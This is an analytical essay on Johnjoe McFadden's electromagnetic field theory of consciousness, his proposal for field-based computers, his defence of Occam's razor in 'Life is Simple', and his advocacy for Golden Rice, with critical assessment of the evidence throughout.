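The cemi theory makes sense of the well-known finding that consciousness often goes with synchronised firing. McFadden cites an experiment from David Leopold's laboratory in Tübingen, where monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. Fluctuations in the local field at around 9 to 30 cycles a second correlated with what the monkeys perceived, but the firing rates of cells in two early visual areas did not. Synchrony is not enough by itself, because some epileptic seizures produce a great deal of it while the patient loses consciousness. McFadden explains this by arguing that such a regular field carries hardly any information.

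Susan Pockett, a neurophysiologist in New Zealand, independently developed a similar theory and also published it in 2000. She identifies conscious experiences with particular patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field. According to McFadden, the field in her theory has no effect on the brain, while in his it influences the firing of neurons and so causes the actions that people feel they have willed. Her theory has trouble explaining how people can talk about their experiences, since speech depends on neurons. McFadden's theory avoids this problem, but it would fail if experiments showed that the brain's own field never alters firing.

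### Experiments on fields and neurons

An early test went against field theories. In 1951 Karl Lashley and two colleagues put gold foil strips and metal pins into monkeys' visual cortex to disrupt electric currents in the tissue, and the monkeys saw as well as before. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, blame this result for decades of neglect and argue that the metal could not have blocked a field that permeates the tissue. Both favour field theories, and Tam Hunt has edited a collection on them with McFadden.

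In Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University, Chiang, Shivacharan and colleagues (2019) studied slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Slow waves of activity pass through this tissue less than once a second. The researchers cut the slices all the way through, leaving no synapses or other direct connections between the two sides, and the waves still crossed gaps of up to 400 micrometres. Hunt and MacIver call this unambiguous proof that ephaptic coupling can transmit information. Chiang and colleagues describe the mechanism in their title only as "consistent with ephaptic coupling".

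Later work makes that interpretation more convincing. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* describes an experiment on six hippocampal slices, each with a complete cut, in which a laser started faster waves, at 5 to 50 cycles a second, on one side of the cut. The waves reached the other side, travelling at about 0.1 metres a second whatever their frequency. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* reports a similar coupling between the halves of cut cortical slices. The coupling disappeared when the experimenters turned one half round. Turning one half would disrupt coupling by an electric field, because the field's effect depends on how the cells line up, but it probably would not disrupt coupling by a chemical leaking across the gap.

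Neurons can influence their neighbours through fields, at least in a dish. The cemi theory requires this influence to matter across a whole living brain, but a wave moving at 0.1 metres a second would take one second to travel 10 centimetres. The wave is slow because the field, though it spreads almost instantly, fades within a short distance, and each new patch of neurons takes time to respond.

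In the 2025 study *Electromagnetic fields modulate neuronal membrane ionic currents through altered cellular calcium homeostasis*, McFadden and his colleagues exposed hippocampal slices for 60 minutes to an external magnetic field of 1 millitesla, alternating at 50 Hz, the frequency of European mains electricity. They reported changes in the ionic currents through neurons' membranes and attributed these to a change in how the cells regulate calcium.

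A field of 1 millitesla is enormous by the brain's standards. The brain's magnetic field just outside the head is about a picotesla (10⁻¹² tesla) at most, a billion times weaker. But the cemi theory depends mainly on electric fields, and here the comparison goes the other way. An alternating magnetic field *B* of frequency *f* induces an electric field whose peak strength, at a distance *r* from the centre of the exposed area, is

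**E = π f B r**

One centimetre from the centre, this gives a field of about 0.0016 volts per metre. According to Hunt and MacIver, the weak fields known to affect neural tissue are at least 60 times stronger, at 0.1 to 5 volts per metre.

The experiment therefore suggests that an hour in a strong mains-frequency magnetic field can alter neurons in a slice, perhaps through calcium. It provides little evidence about the brain's own field, which is magnetically far weaker and probably acts through a different mechanism. The effects of such exposures are also inconsistent. *Cross-Frequency Magnetic Modulation of Hippocampal Synaptic Plasticity*, a review, reports that low-frequency magnetic fields strengthened the lasting synaptic changes that underlie learning in several slice studies, but weakened them in another that used 2 millitesla at 15 cycles a second.

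McFadden puts more weight on research by Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller into working memory, which holds a few items in mind for several seconds. They found that the neurons encoding an item vary from trial to trial while the electric field stays more stable. He considers this a serious challenge to theories based on neurons. But the field adds up the activity of many cells, and totals usually vary less than their parts, so the field's stability doesn't show that the brain reads the memory from it.

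### Objections and standing

Donald's review of *Quantum Evolution* attacked the book's final chapter as well as its quantum biology. He could not see why a field spread across the brain should unify experience any better than a pattern of firing spread across it. He also accused McFadden of confusing the ordinary field with the wave function that describes it in quantum theory.

McFadden in effect answers the first complaint by distinguishing between combining information in time and in space. He compares the field to Wi-Fi, since a phone anywhere in range can download the same film. But each point in a field holds only the sum of what its sources contribute, and a total of 5 could come from 2 + 3 or 4 + 1. A phone can recover a film from a Wi-Fi signal because the router encodes it for that purpose. Nobody has shown that neurons can recover the contents of a thought from the field in this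 way.

His explanation of split-brain patients makes the problem worse. Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves, and early studies suggested that each half then had its own consciousness. In 2020 McFadden attributed this to fields fading too quickly to cross the brain without relays of synchronised neurons, which the operation severs. By 2023 newer studies had suggested that the patients' consciousness stays unified, and McFadden wrote that his theory predicted this, because the brain still has a single field. These opposite results cannot both count as support for the theory. In his 2020 explanation McFadden also concedes much of Donald's point, because he makes networks of neurons responsible for unity across the brain.

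Another common objection is that if consciousness is an electromagnetic field, scanners and power lines ought to change people's experience. McFadden, following Pockett, replies that these fields barely affect EEG recordings, probably because their strength and frequency do not match what neurons respond to. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which delivers magnetic pulses through a coil held against the head, does affect perception and movement. He expects outside fields to disrupt thoughts but not to create coherent ones, because the brain evolved to decode only its own signals. This is a fair defence, but magnetic stimulation is weak evidence for the theory because the pulses make neurons fire, which would have an effect under any neural theory of consciousness.

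It is harder to see how anyone could test the field separately from the firing, since both involve the same currents. Leo Poom, a psychologist at Uppsala University who is sympathetic to field theories, acknowledges this difficulty in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* (2026). The paper suggests disturbing the field while leaving the firing intact, perhaps in patients who already have electrodes in their brains, to see whether their experience changes. For McFadden's version, the separation can never be complete, because a person whose neurons all fired exactly as before would describe exactly the same experience. At best, an experimenter could hold the firing steady in one sensory area and look for changes further on.

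McFadden has suggested testing the theory by directing radio-frequency or microwave fields at a person's brain during a decision. He predicts that the fields would strengthen or suppress the person's response, depending on their frequency and timing. A positive result would be good evidence that fields influence decisions but would not show that the brain's own field is the conscious part.

Consciousness researchers still treat field theories as marginal. Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet (2026), in *Consciousness in the Brain*, place them partly outside their main categories and call them active but generally speculative. Researchers have at least run large tests of the better-known theories. The COGITATE consortium recorded brain activity from 256 people, and its results challenged both global workspace theory and integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with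 how much a system integrates information. Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, call McFadden's the leading field theory, but they note that he has been less willing than Pockett to say which field patterns go with which experiences. Poom similarly complains that it is hard to derive predictions from most field theories until they specify what makes a field conscious.

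### A computer with a field of its own

Engineers take great care to stop the parts of a computer from interfering with one another electromagnetically. According to McFadden's theory, this prevents a computer from being conscious, however fast or complex it is. McFadden counts it as a success for the theory that it implies computers aren't conscious, as most people believe. But a theory of consciousness should help to settle whether most people are right about this.

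In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (June 2025), McFadden extended the argument to intelligence. The only computers known to have either general intelligence or consciousness, he observes, are human brains. He thinks the simplest explanation is that general intelligence depends on consciousness, and that conventional computers can therefore have neither. If the cemi theory is right, conventional computers lack consciousness, but the conclusion that they also lack general intelligence requires the further assumption that the two always occur together. His evidence for that assumption comes from only one species, humans.

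The alternative he proposes is a hybrid machine with three layers:

1. A digital layer does conventional computing with logic gates and neural networks, and also generates electromagnetic fields.
2. In a field layer, made of parts such as resonators, waveguides and antennas, these fields combine and interfere.
3. An interaction layer senses the resulting field and uses it to change how the logic gates behave, for example through field-sensitive transistors.

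The loop is modelled on the one McFadden sees in the brain. He hopes it would save energy, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku on about 28 million watts. He calls the design "very sketchy", and it includes no circuit or worked calculation. He also acknowledges that nobody knows how such a machine would learn or cope with electrical noise.

His best precedent is a chip from the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Researchers there began with random configurations of a reprogrammable chip and repeatedly selected those that were better at telling two tones apart. After 5,000 generations, the chip did this well. Some of its components had no wires connecting them to the input or output, yet removing them made the chip perform worse. McFadden thinks fields likely coupled parts of the chip, although in 2020 he had said the coupling was with a radio that the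 researchers played at night. The result shows that selection can exploit physical effects that a circuit diagram leaves out, but it doesn't establish which effect was involved, since components can also influence each other through a shared power supply. The chip's task was also far simpler than anything that would require general intelligence.

A deeper problem with expecting the field to add intelligence is that a digital computer can simulate classical fields. McFadden points out that one could calculate the pattern iron filings form around a magnet. Given enough time, an ordinary computer could therefore work out any answer the field layer produced, to any useful accuracy. A field might do some calculations faster or with fewer resources, but if it adds anything that simulation cannot, that would have to be conscious experience.

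By late 2026, AI systems on conventional chips can discuss almost any subject, write large programs and prove new mathematical results. If that amounts to general intelligence, either intelligence does not require consciousness or digital machines can be conscious. The first possibility is compatible with the cemi theory but removes the 2025 paper's main reason for building a field computer to achieve general intelligence. The second contradicts the theory. McFadden could still deny that these systems have general intelligence, but he would need a better test than the three examples in his paper.

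One is a line by the war poet Wilfred Owen, in which red lips are "not so red" as the bloodstained stones kissed by dead English soldiers. (The paper gives its source as "The Glorious Dead", but the poem is "Greater Love".) McFadden expected a computer without access to literary criticism to conclude that the line compares the redness of lips and blood. Language models now explain it much as he does, as a contrast between lovers' kisses and young men's deaths. Their training data probably included criticism of Owen, so an unpublished poem would be a fairer test, but computers no longer show the inability he set out to explain.

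He takes the second example from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who asked in 2018 how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. A chatbot can sensibly advise stopping the wheel, turning it backwards, and cutting whatever is wound too tightly to pull free. A robot might well fumble the repair. But McFadden himself holds that the nonconscious mind mostly handles the fine control of movement, so clumsiness would not be a sign that the robot lacked consciousness.

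The third is the impossible triangle, or Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist. McFadden cites studies from 2024 in which AI systems struggled with such figures, but those are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. The Penrose triangle is also so famous that a model may simply recognise it, so newly drawn figures would be a better test. McFadden accepts that an AI could discover the contradiction by trying to reconstruct the object in three dimensions. The remaining difference is in how people and machines reach the answer, and perhaps in how quickly.

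He writes that the only definitive proof of a theory of consciousness would be to build a conscious machine on its principles. He leaves open how anyone would tell that the machine was conscious and whether it could feel happiness, sadness or pain, and suggests that only a conscious AI could answer these questions. But an ordinary chatbot can already produce the words "I am in pain", and his theory gives him reason to dismiss them, so he would need some other way to decide whether to believe the same words from a field computer. The paper does not discuss what the machine's builders should do in the meantime if it might be suffering.

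## Life is Simple, Occam's razor and writing for the public

The 2025 paper on field computing begins its argument with Occam's razor, which McFadden had already been promoting for several years. McFadden (2021) writes in *Life is Simple* that his interest began when a colleague, Hans Westerhoff, argued in a talk at Surrey that the razor has no place in biology because life is too complex. McFadden drove past a sign to the village of Ockham every day on his way to work but knew almost nothing about William of Occam, so he looked him up that evening. In his own talk the next day, he replied that the razor rules out only entities "beyond necessity", so biologists may add as many as their evidence requires.

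*Life is Simple* claims that a preference for simplicity separates science from every other way of making sense of the world.

### The friar and his influence

William of Occam (about 1287–1347) was a Franciscan friar who studied and taught at Oxford. Medieval philosophers, following Aristotle, held that things of the same kind share a real essence, called a universal. On this view, all fathers share in fatherhood. William thought this unnecessary, since a father is simply a man with children. He also rejected final causes, the purposes said to explain why things exist, such as wood existing to make fire. Thomas Aquinas had relied on universals in his proofs of God's existence, so William's argument threatened those proofs. William kept his faith, but held that reason could not support it.

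The Church summoned William of Ockham to Avignon on a charge of teaching heresy, and there he joined a dispute over property. The Church argued that Jesus had owned a purse and passed on his ownership, and that this justified its great wealth. William denied that Jesus had owned one, accused the pope of heresy, and in 1328 fled to the protection of the Holy Roman Emperor, Louis IV. In *The Man and the Maxim*, the psychologist Terence Hines (2022) credits McFadden with first showing him why the purse mattered.

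The best-known wording of the razor, "entities should not be multiplied beyond necessity", does not appear in William's surviving works, though he wrote similar sentences. The idea predated him, and the theologian Libert Froidmont named it three centuries later.

McFadden traces the razor from William of Ockham to modern physics. In fourteenth-century Paris, Jean Buridan argued it was better to suppose that the small Earth spins than that the whole sky does. Newton made the razor his first rule of reasoning. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, called the theory "exceedingly simple". Einstein spent about a decade trying to build a theory of gravity from as many facts as possible, then looked for the simplest equations first, which led him to general relativity.

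Reviewers mostly enjoyed the book, but several doubted that one principle could explain so much. Prospect's *Occam's razor and the limits of simplicity* (2021) called it enthralling but raised the possibility that McFadden had been on a "confirmation-bias trip". Clegg (2021) liked the medieval half but learned little from the rest. The historian of science Geoffrey Cantor (2021), in *Life Is Simple, by Johnjoe McFadden*, objected that the book sorts past thinkers into heroes and villains by modern standards. For example, McFadden dismisses as superfluous invisible fluids such as the ether, which was once thought to fill space, but Cantor points out that physicists used them to simplify science by connecting phenomena that had seemed unrelated. An ether adds an entity but may remove the need for several separate explanations, and the razor alone cannot settle which matters more.

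### Was Copernicus's system simpler?

McFadden's main historical example is Copernicus, who put the sun, instead of the Earth, at the centre of the planets' motions. Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's ancient one, so McFadden argues that its appeal lay in its simplicity.

A little geometry shows what Copernicus gained. Let **P** be a planet's position measured from the sun, and **E** the Earth's. Seen from the Earth, the planet's position is

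**P − E**

Seen from the Earth, a planet's motion combines its own orbit, which takes the planet's year, with the Earth's orbit, which takes ours. An astronomer who keeps the Earth still must therefore give each planet two motions. Ptolemy did this with a large circle and an epicycle, a smaller circle whose centre travels round the large one. In each of his five planetary models, one of the two circular motions stays in step with the sun's motion, for no stated reason. Copernicus explained all five of these matches by the Earth's motion. He also explained that Mars sometimes appears to move backwards because the Earth is overtaking it.

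The objection is that Copernicus insisted on perfect circles and uniform motion, and had to add small epicycles of his own to match the observations. The historian Thomas Kuhn concluded that Copernicus's system was neither more accurate nor significantly simpler than Ptolemy's. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, counted the circles each system needed for the planets' main motions: 18 for Copernicus and 15 for Ptolemy. Both systems' predictions for Mars could be wrong by about 5°.

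Gingerich also attacked the popular story that astronomers had kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system until it was close to collapse. He recomputed the tables in use around 1500 and found that they followed Ptolemy's original scheme. Jim Al-Khalili, McFadden's co-author on *Life on the Edge*, still repeats the story in *Cutting Down Ockham's Razor* (2022), an essay against the razor.

McFadden (2023), in *Razor sharp* (*Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*), replies that the number of circles is the wrong measure of simplicity, because Copernicus removed large, arbitrary features and added only tiny corrections. Gingerich's own analysis supports him. Astronomers could see a planet's direction but not its distance, so Ptolemy could enlarge or shrink each planet's pair of circles without affecting the others. In Copernicus's system every planet shares the same **E**, which fixes the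 relative sizes of all the orbits. Gingerich calls this a "profound simplification". Copernicus used more circles but fewer independent assumptions, and McFadden is right that the number of assumptions matters more.

The example still doesn't show that simplicity settled the question. McFadden lists the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe among those convinced by simplicity, but Brahe praised the system's economy and still rejected it. He proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary Earth. In that arrangement the sun's position seen from the Earth is −**E**, and adding **P** gives **P** − **E** again, so Brahe's system produces the same appearances and fixes the same relative sizes. Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Brahe's. Brahe's became untenable only with Newton's physics, in which a massive sun cannot circle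 a much lighter Earth.

The science writer Philip Ball writes in *The Tyranny of Simple Explanations* that he has found no case in which Occam's razor settled a scientific debate between rival theories.

### The dice argument

McFadden's best argument for the razor comes from Bayesian inference, a method of revising probabilities as evidence arrives. Someone secretly rolls one of two dice, one with six sides and one with sixty, and calls out "five". Either die could have produced it, but the chance is 1/6 with the first and only 1/60 with the second. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds before the roll by the ratio of these chances:

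**odds after = odds before × (1/6 ÷ 1/60) = odds before × 10**

If the two dice were equally likely beforehand, the six-sided die is now ten times as likely as the other, a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. If the number had been 39, it could not have come from the six-sided die. McFadden applies the same reasoning to astronomy. Ptolemy's large, adjustable epicycles could have fitted many different skies, so his model gave a low probability to the one astronomers saw.

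The calculation is sound, but it depends on how likely the person was to use each die in the first place. If the person uses the sixty-sided die 99 times in 100, that die is still about ten times as likely as the other to have produced the five. A scientist comparing two theories seldom knows the equivalent odds.

It also favours theories that make sharp predictions, which a theory can do without being simple. Suppose thirty faces of the sixty-sided die read "five". It now has a 1/2 chance of producing a five, so rolling a five favours it over the six-sided die by three to one, although it has ten times as many faces and a more complicated pattern of numbers. Simple theories often make sharper predictions because they have fewer adjustable parts, but one has to check this in each case.

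One formal measure of simplicity, algorithmic information content, is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a description, and this length varies with the programming language. *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics* lists several alternatives, including effective complexity and logical depth, and notes that such measures are hard to connect with what scientists do. For everyday use, McFadden's *A Simple Way to Navigate Life's Complexity* (2022) suggests comparing the lengths of rival explanations. This works well against the claim that Bill Gates, doctors and vaccine makers conspired to release a virus containing computer chips. It doesn't help decide whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory accident, because either explanation fits in a sentence.

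McFadden wrote that essay as a reply to Al-Khalili's, and the two friends disagree about God. Al-Khalili argues that creationism is simpler than evolution, and counts this against the razor. McFadden considers God "maximally complex". He reasons that an omnipotent God could have made any of infinitely many universes, so the probability of God making this one is one divided by infinity, or zero. But this assumes that God chose at random, which few believers think. The two also measure simplicity differently, since Al-Khalili counts causes and McFadden counts possible outcomes. Hines notes that William never used the razor to dispense with God.

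In biology, the disagreement has practical consequences. McFadden imagines a cell that can turn one compound into another by three routes. A method that seeks the closest fit to noisy data might send 90% of the flow through one route and 5% through each of the others, while a method that favours simplicity might assign everything to the first. He prefers the second result until there is evidence for the minor routes, but says he is not claiming that they are inactive. This is a reasonable way to avoid fitting noise, but it could mislead someone choosing a drug target, because if a drug blocked the main route, a bacterium might survive by using a minor one. His own group's model of the tuberculosis bacillus aimed for completeness instead. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, conclude that scientific progress sometimes requires more complex models.

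### The simplest possible universe

William's razor is advice about reasoning and does not require the world to be simple. McFadden also defends a strong version, which holds that the universe is about as simple as it can be while still allowing life. In his Aeon essay "Why simplicity works", McFadden considers apparent counterexamples. Trillions of neutrinos pass through the human body each second and seem to do nothing, but the reactions that power stars cannot happen without releasing them. Dark matter also seems unnecessary, but it helped gather the gas that became galaxies.

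McFadden extends a theory by the physicist Lee Smolin to explain why the universe should be so simple. Smolin proposes that black holes produce new universes whose physical constants differ slightly from their parent's. Universes that make many black holes have many descendants, so they come to dominate. McFadden adds an analogy with genes, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Nature is pleased with simplicity*. When human ancestors came to depend less on smell, natural selection no longer weeded out mutations that disabled their smell genes, and hundreds of these genes stopped working. He suggests that universes lose unnecessary features in a similar way, leaving the simplest universes that can make black holes.

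McFadden calls this speculative and reports that Smolin is not convinced. The comparison with genes is also weaker than it looks, since many of the smell genes that no longer work are still in human DNA. Hines asks what a universe has in place of genes, and finds it odd to defend simplicity with a multiverse, which he calls "extraordinarily unparsimonious". A defender could answer that one simple law might generate many universes, but this again depends on whether simplicity means few laws or few things.

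### One problem or two?

In *Brain wifi*, another Aeon essay, McFadden (2021) told general readers that electromagnetic fields might make conscious AI possible. He complained that neurobiologists treat the brain's field as no more relevant to how the brain works than a car's exhaust is to its steering. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, he used Occam's razor to argue that general intelligence depends on consciousness, since treating the two as one problem is simpler than treating them separately.

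His own dice argument offers a way to test this step. If general intelligence requires consciousness, then humans, who are generally intelligent, must also be conscious, with a probability of 1. Suppose instead that the two are separate, and that a brain with general intelligence is also conscious with probability *q*. The human case then favours McFadden's hypothesis by only

**1 / q to 1**

If *q* is a half, this is two to one. But human intelligence may have evolved in animals that were already conscious. In that case *q* could be 0.9 or higher, and the evidence would barely favour either side. Adding more humans to the sample adds little evidence, because they all inherited the same kind of brain.

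The reduction is also incomplete. McFadden observes that the pain of a stubbed toe, a very simple conscious experience, can interrupt the most complex thought. An account of why the toe hurts would not explain how people interpret poems. Even if intelligence requires consciousness, it must also require something else, which leaves a second problem to solve. In *Razor sharp* he mentions Hickam's dictum, the medical saying that a patient may have more than one disease, and the dictum applies here too.

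The razor therefore can't justify this step without independent evidence, though it may be a reason to investigate the idea. An experiment could support the idea by showing that people lose the ability to solve new problems when they are unaware of the relevant information, even though their brains still process it. Evidence that the brain's field contributes to reasoning would support his own theory more.

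### Human nature, journalism and Golden Rice

McFadden's public writing began well before *Life is Simple*. With the literary scholar Robin Headlam Wells, he edited *Human Nature: Fact and Fiction* (2006), in which scientists and writers discuss whether human nature exists. Its contributors included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher A. C. Grayling and the novelists Ian McEwan and Philip Pullman. In a 2014 post about eugenics on his website, McFadden complained that writers, philosophers and social scientists had spent most of a century denying "an essential core of humanity". This phrase is in some tension with his later admiration for William of Occam, who denied that humans share a real essence, although a biologist can describe what people have in common without believing in universals.

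He has written for the Guardian on quantum mechanics, evolution and genetically modified crops, and his agency, Pew Literary, also lists gene cloning and synthetic biology among his subjects. He argues most forcefully for Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In a December 2014 post, he wrote that vitamin A deficiency blinds half a million children a year and accused the crop's opponents of "ecological neo-colonialism" for keeping it from the poor. He later wrote in *Razor sharp* that the rice is safe to eat and objected that many countries still ban it.

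Opponents, including Greenpeace and the Philippine farmers' network MASIPAG, argue that varied diets, vitamin supplements and fortified foods are better remedies, that the added genes could spread to other rice, and that the crop could make farmers more dependent on outside seed suppliers. They also consider the safety testing inadequate. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States have reviewed the rice and raised no safety objections, so McFadden's position on safety is well supported. Whether the rice is the best remedy is less settled. It is also odd to accuse Filipino farmers of "neo-colonialism" for objecting to a crop in their own country.

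Low yields, as well as opposition, delayed Golden Rice. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that the version in field trials yielded less than comparable local varieties, so breeders had to continue with another. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial cultivation, and farmers brought in the first sizeable harvest the following year. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit and halted planting until the developers could prove that the crop was safe and met all legal requirements. The harvests before the ruling were too small to show whether Golden Rice prevents blindness.
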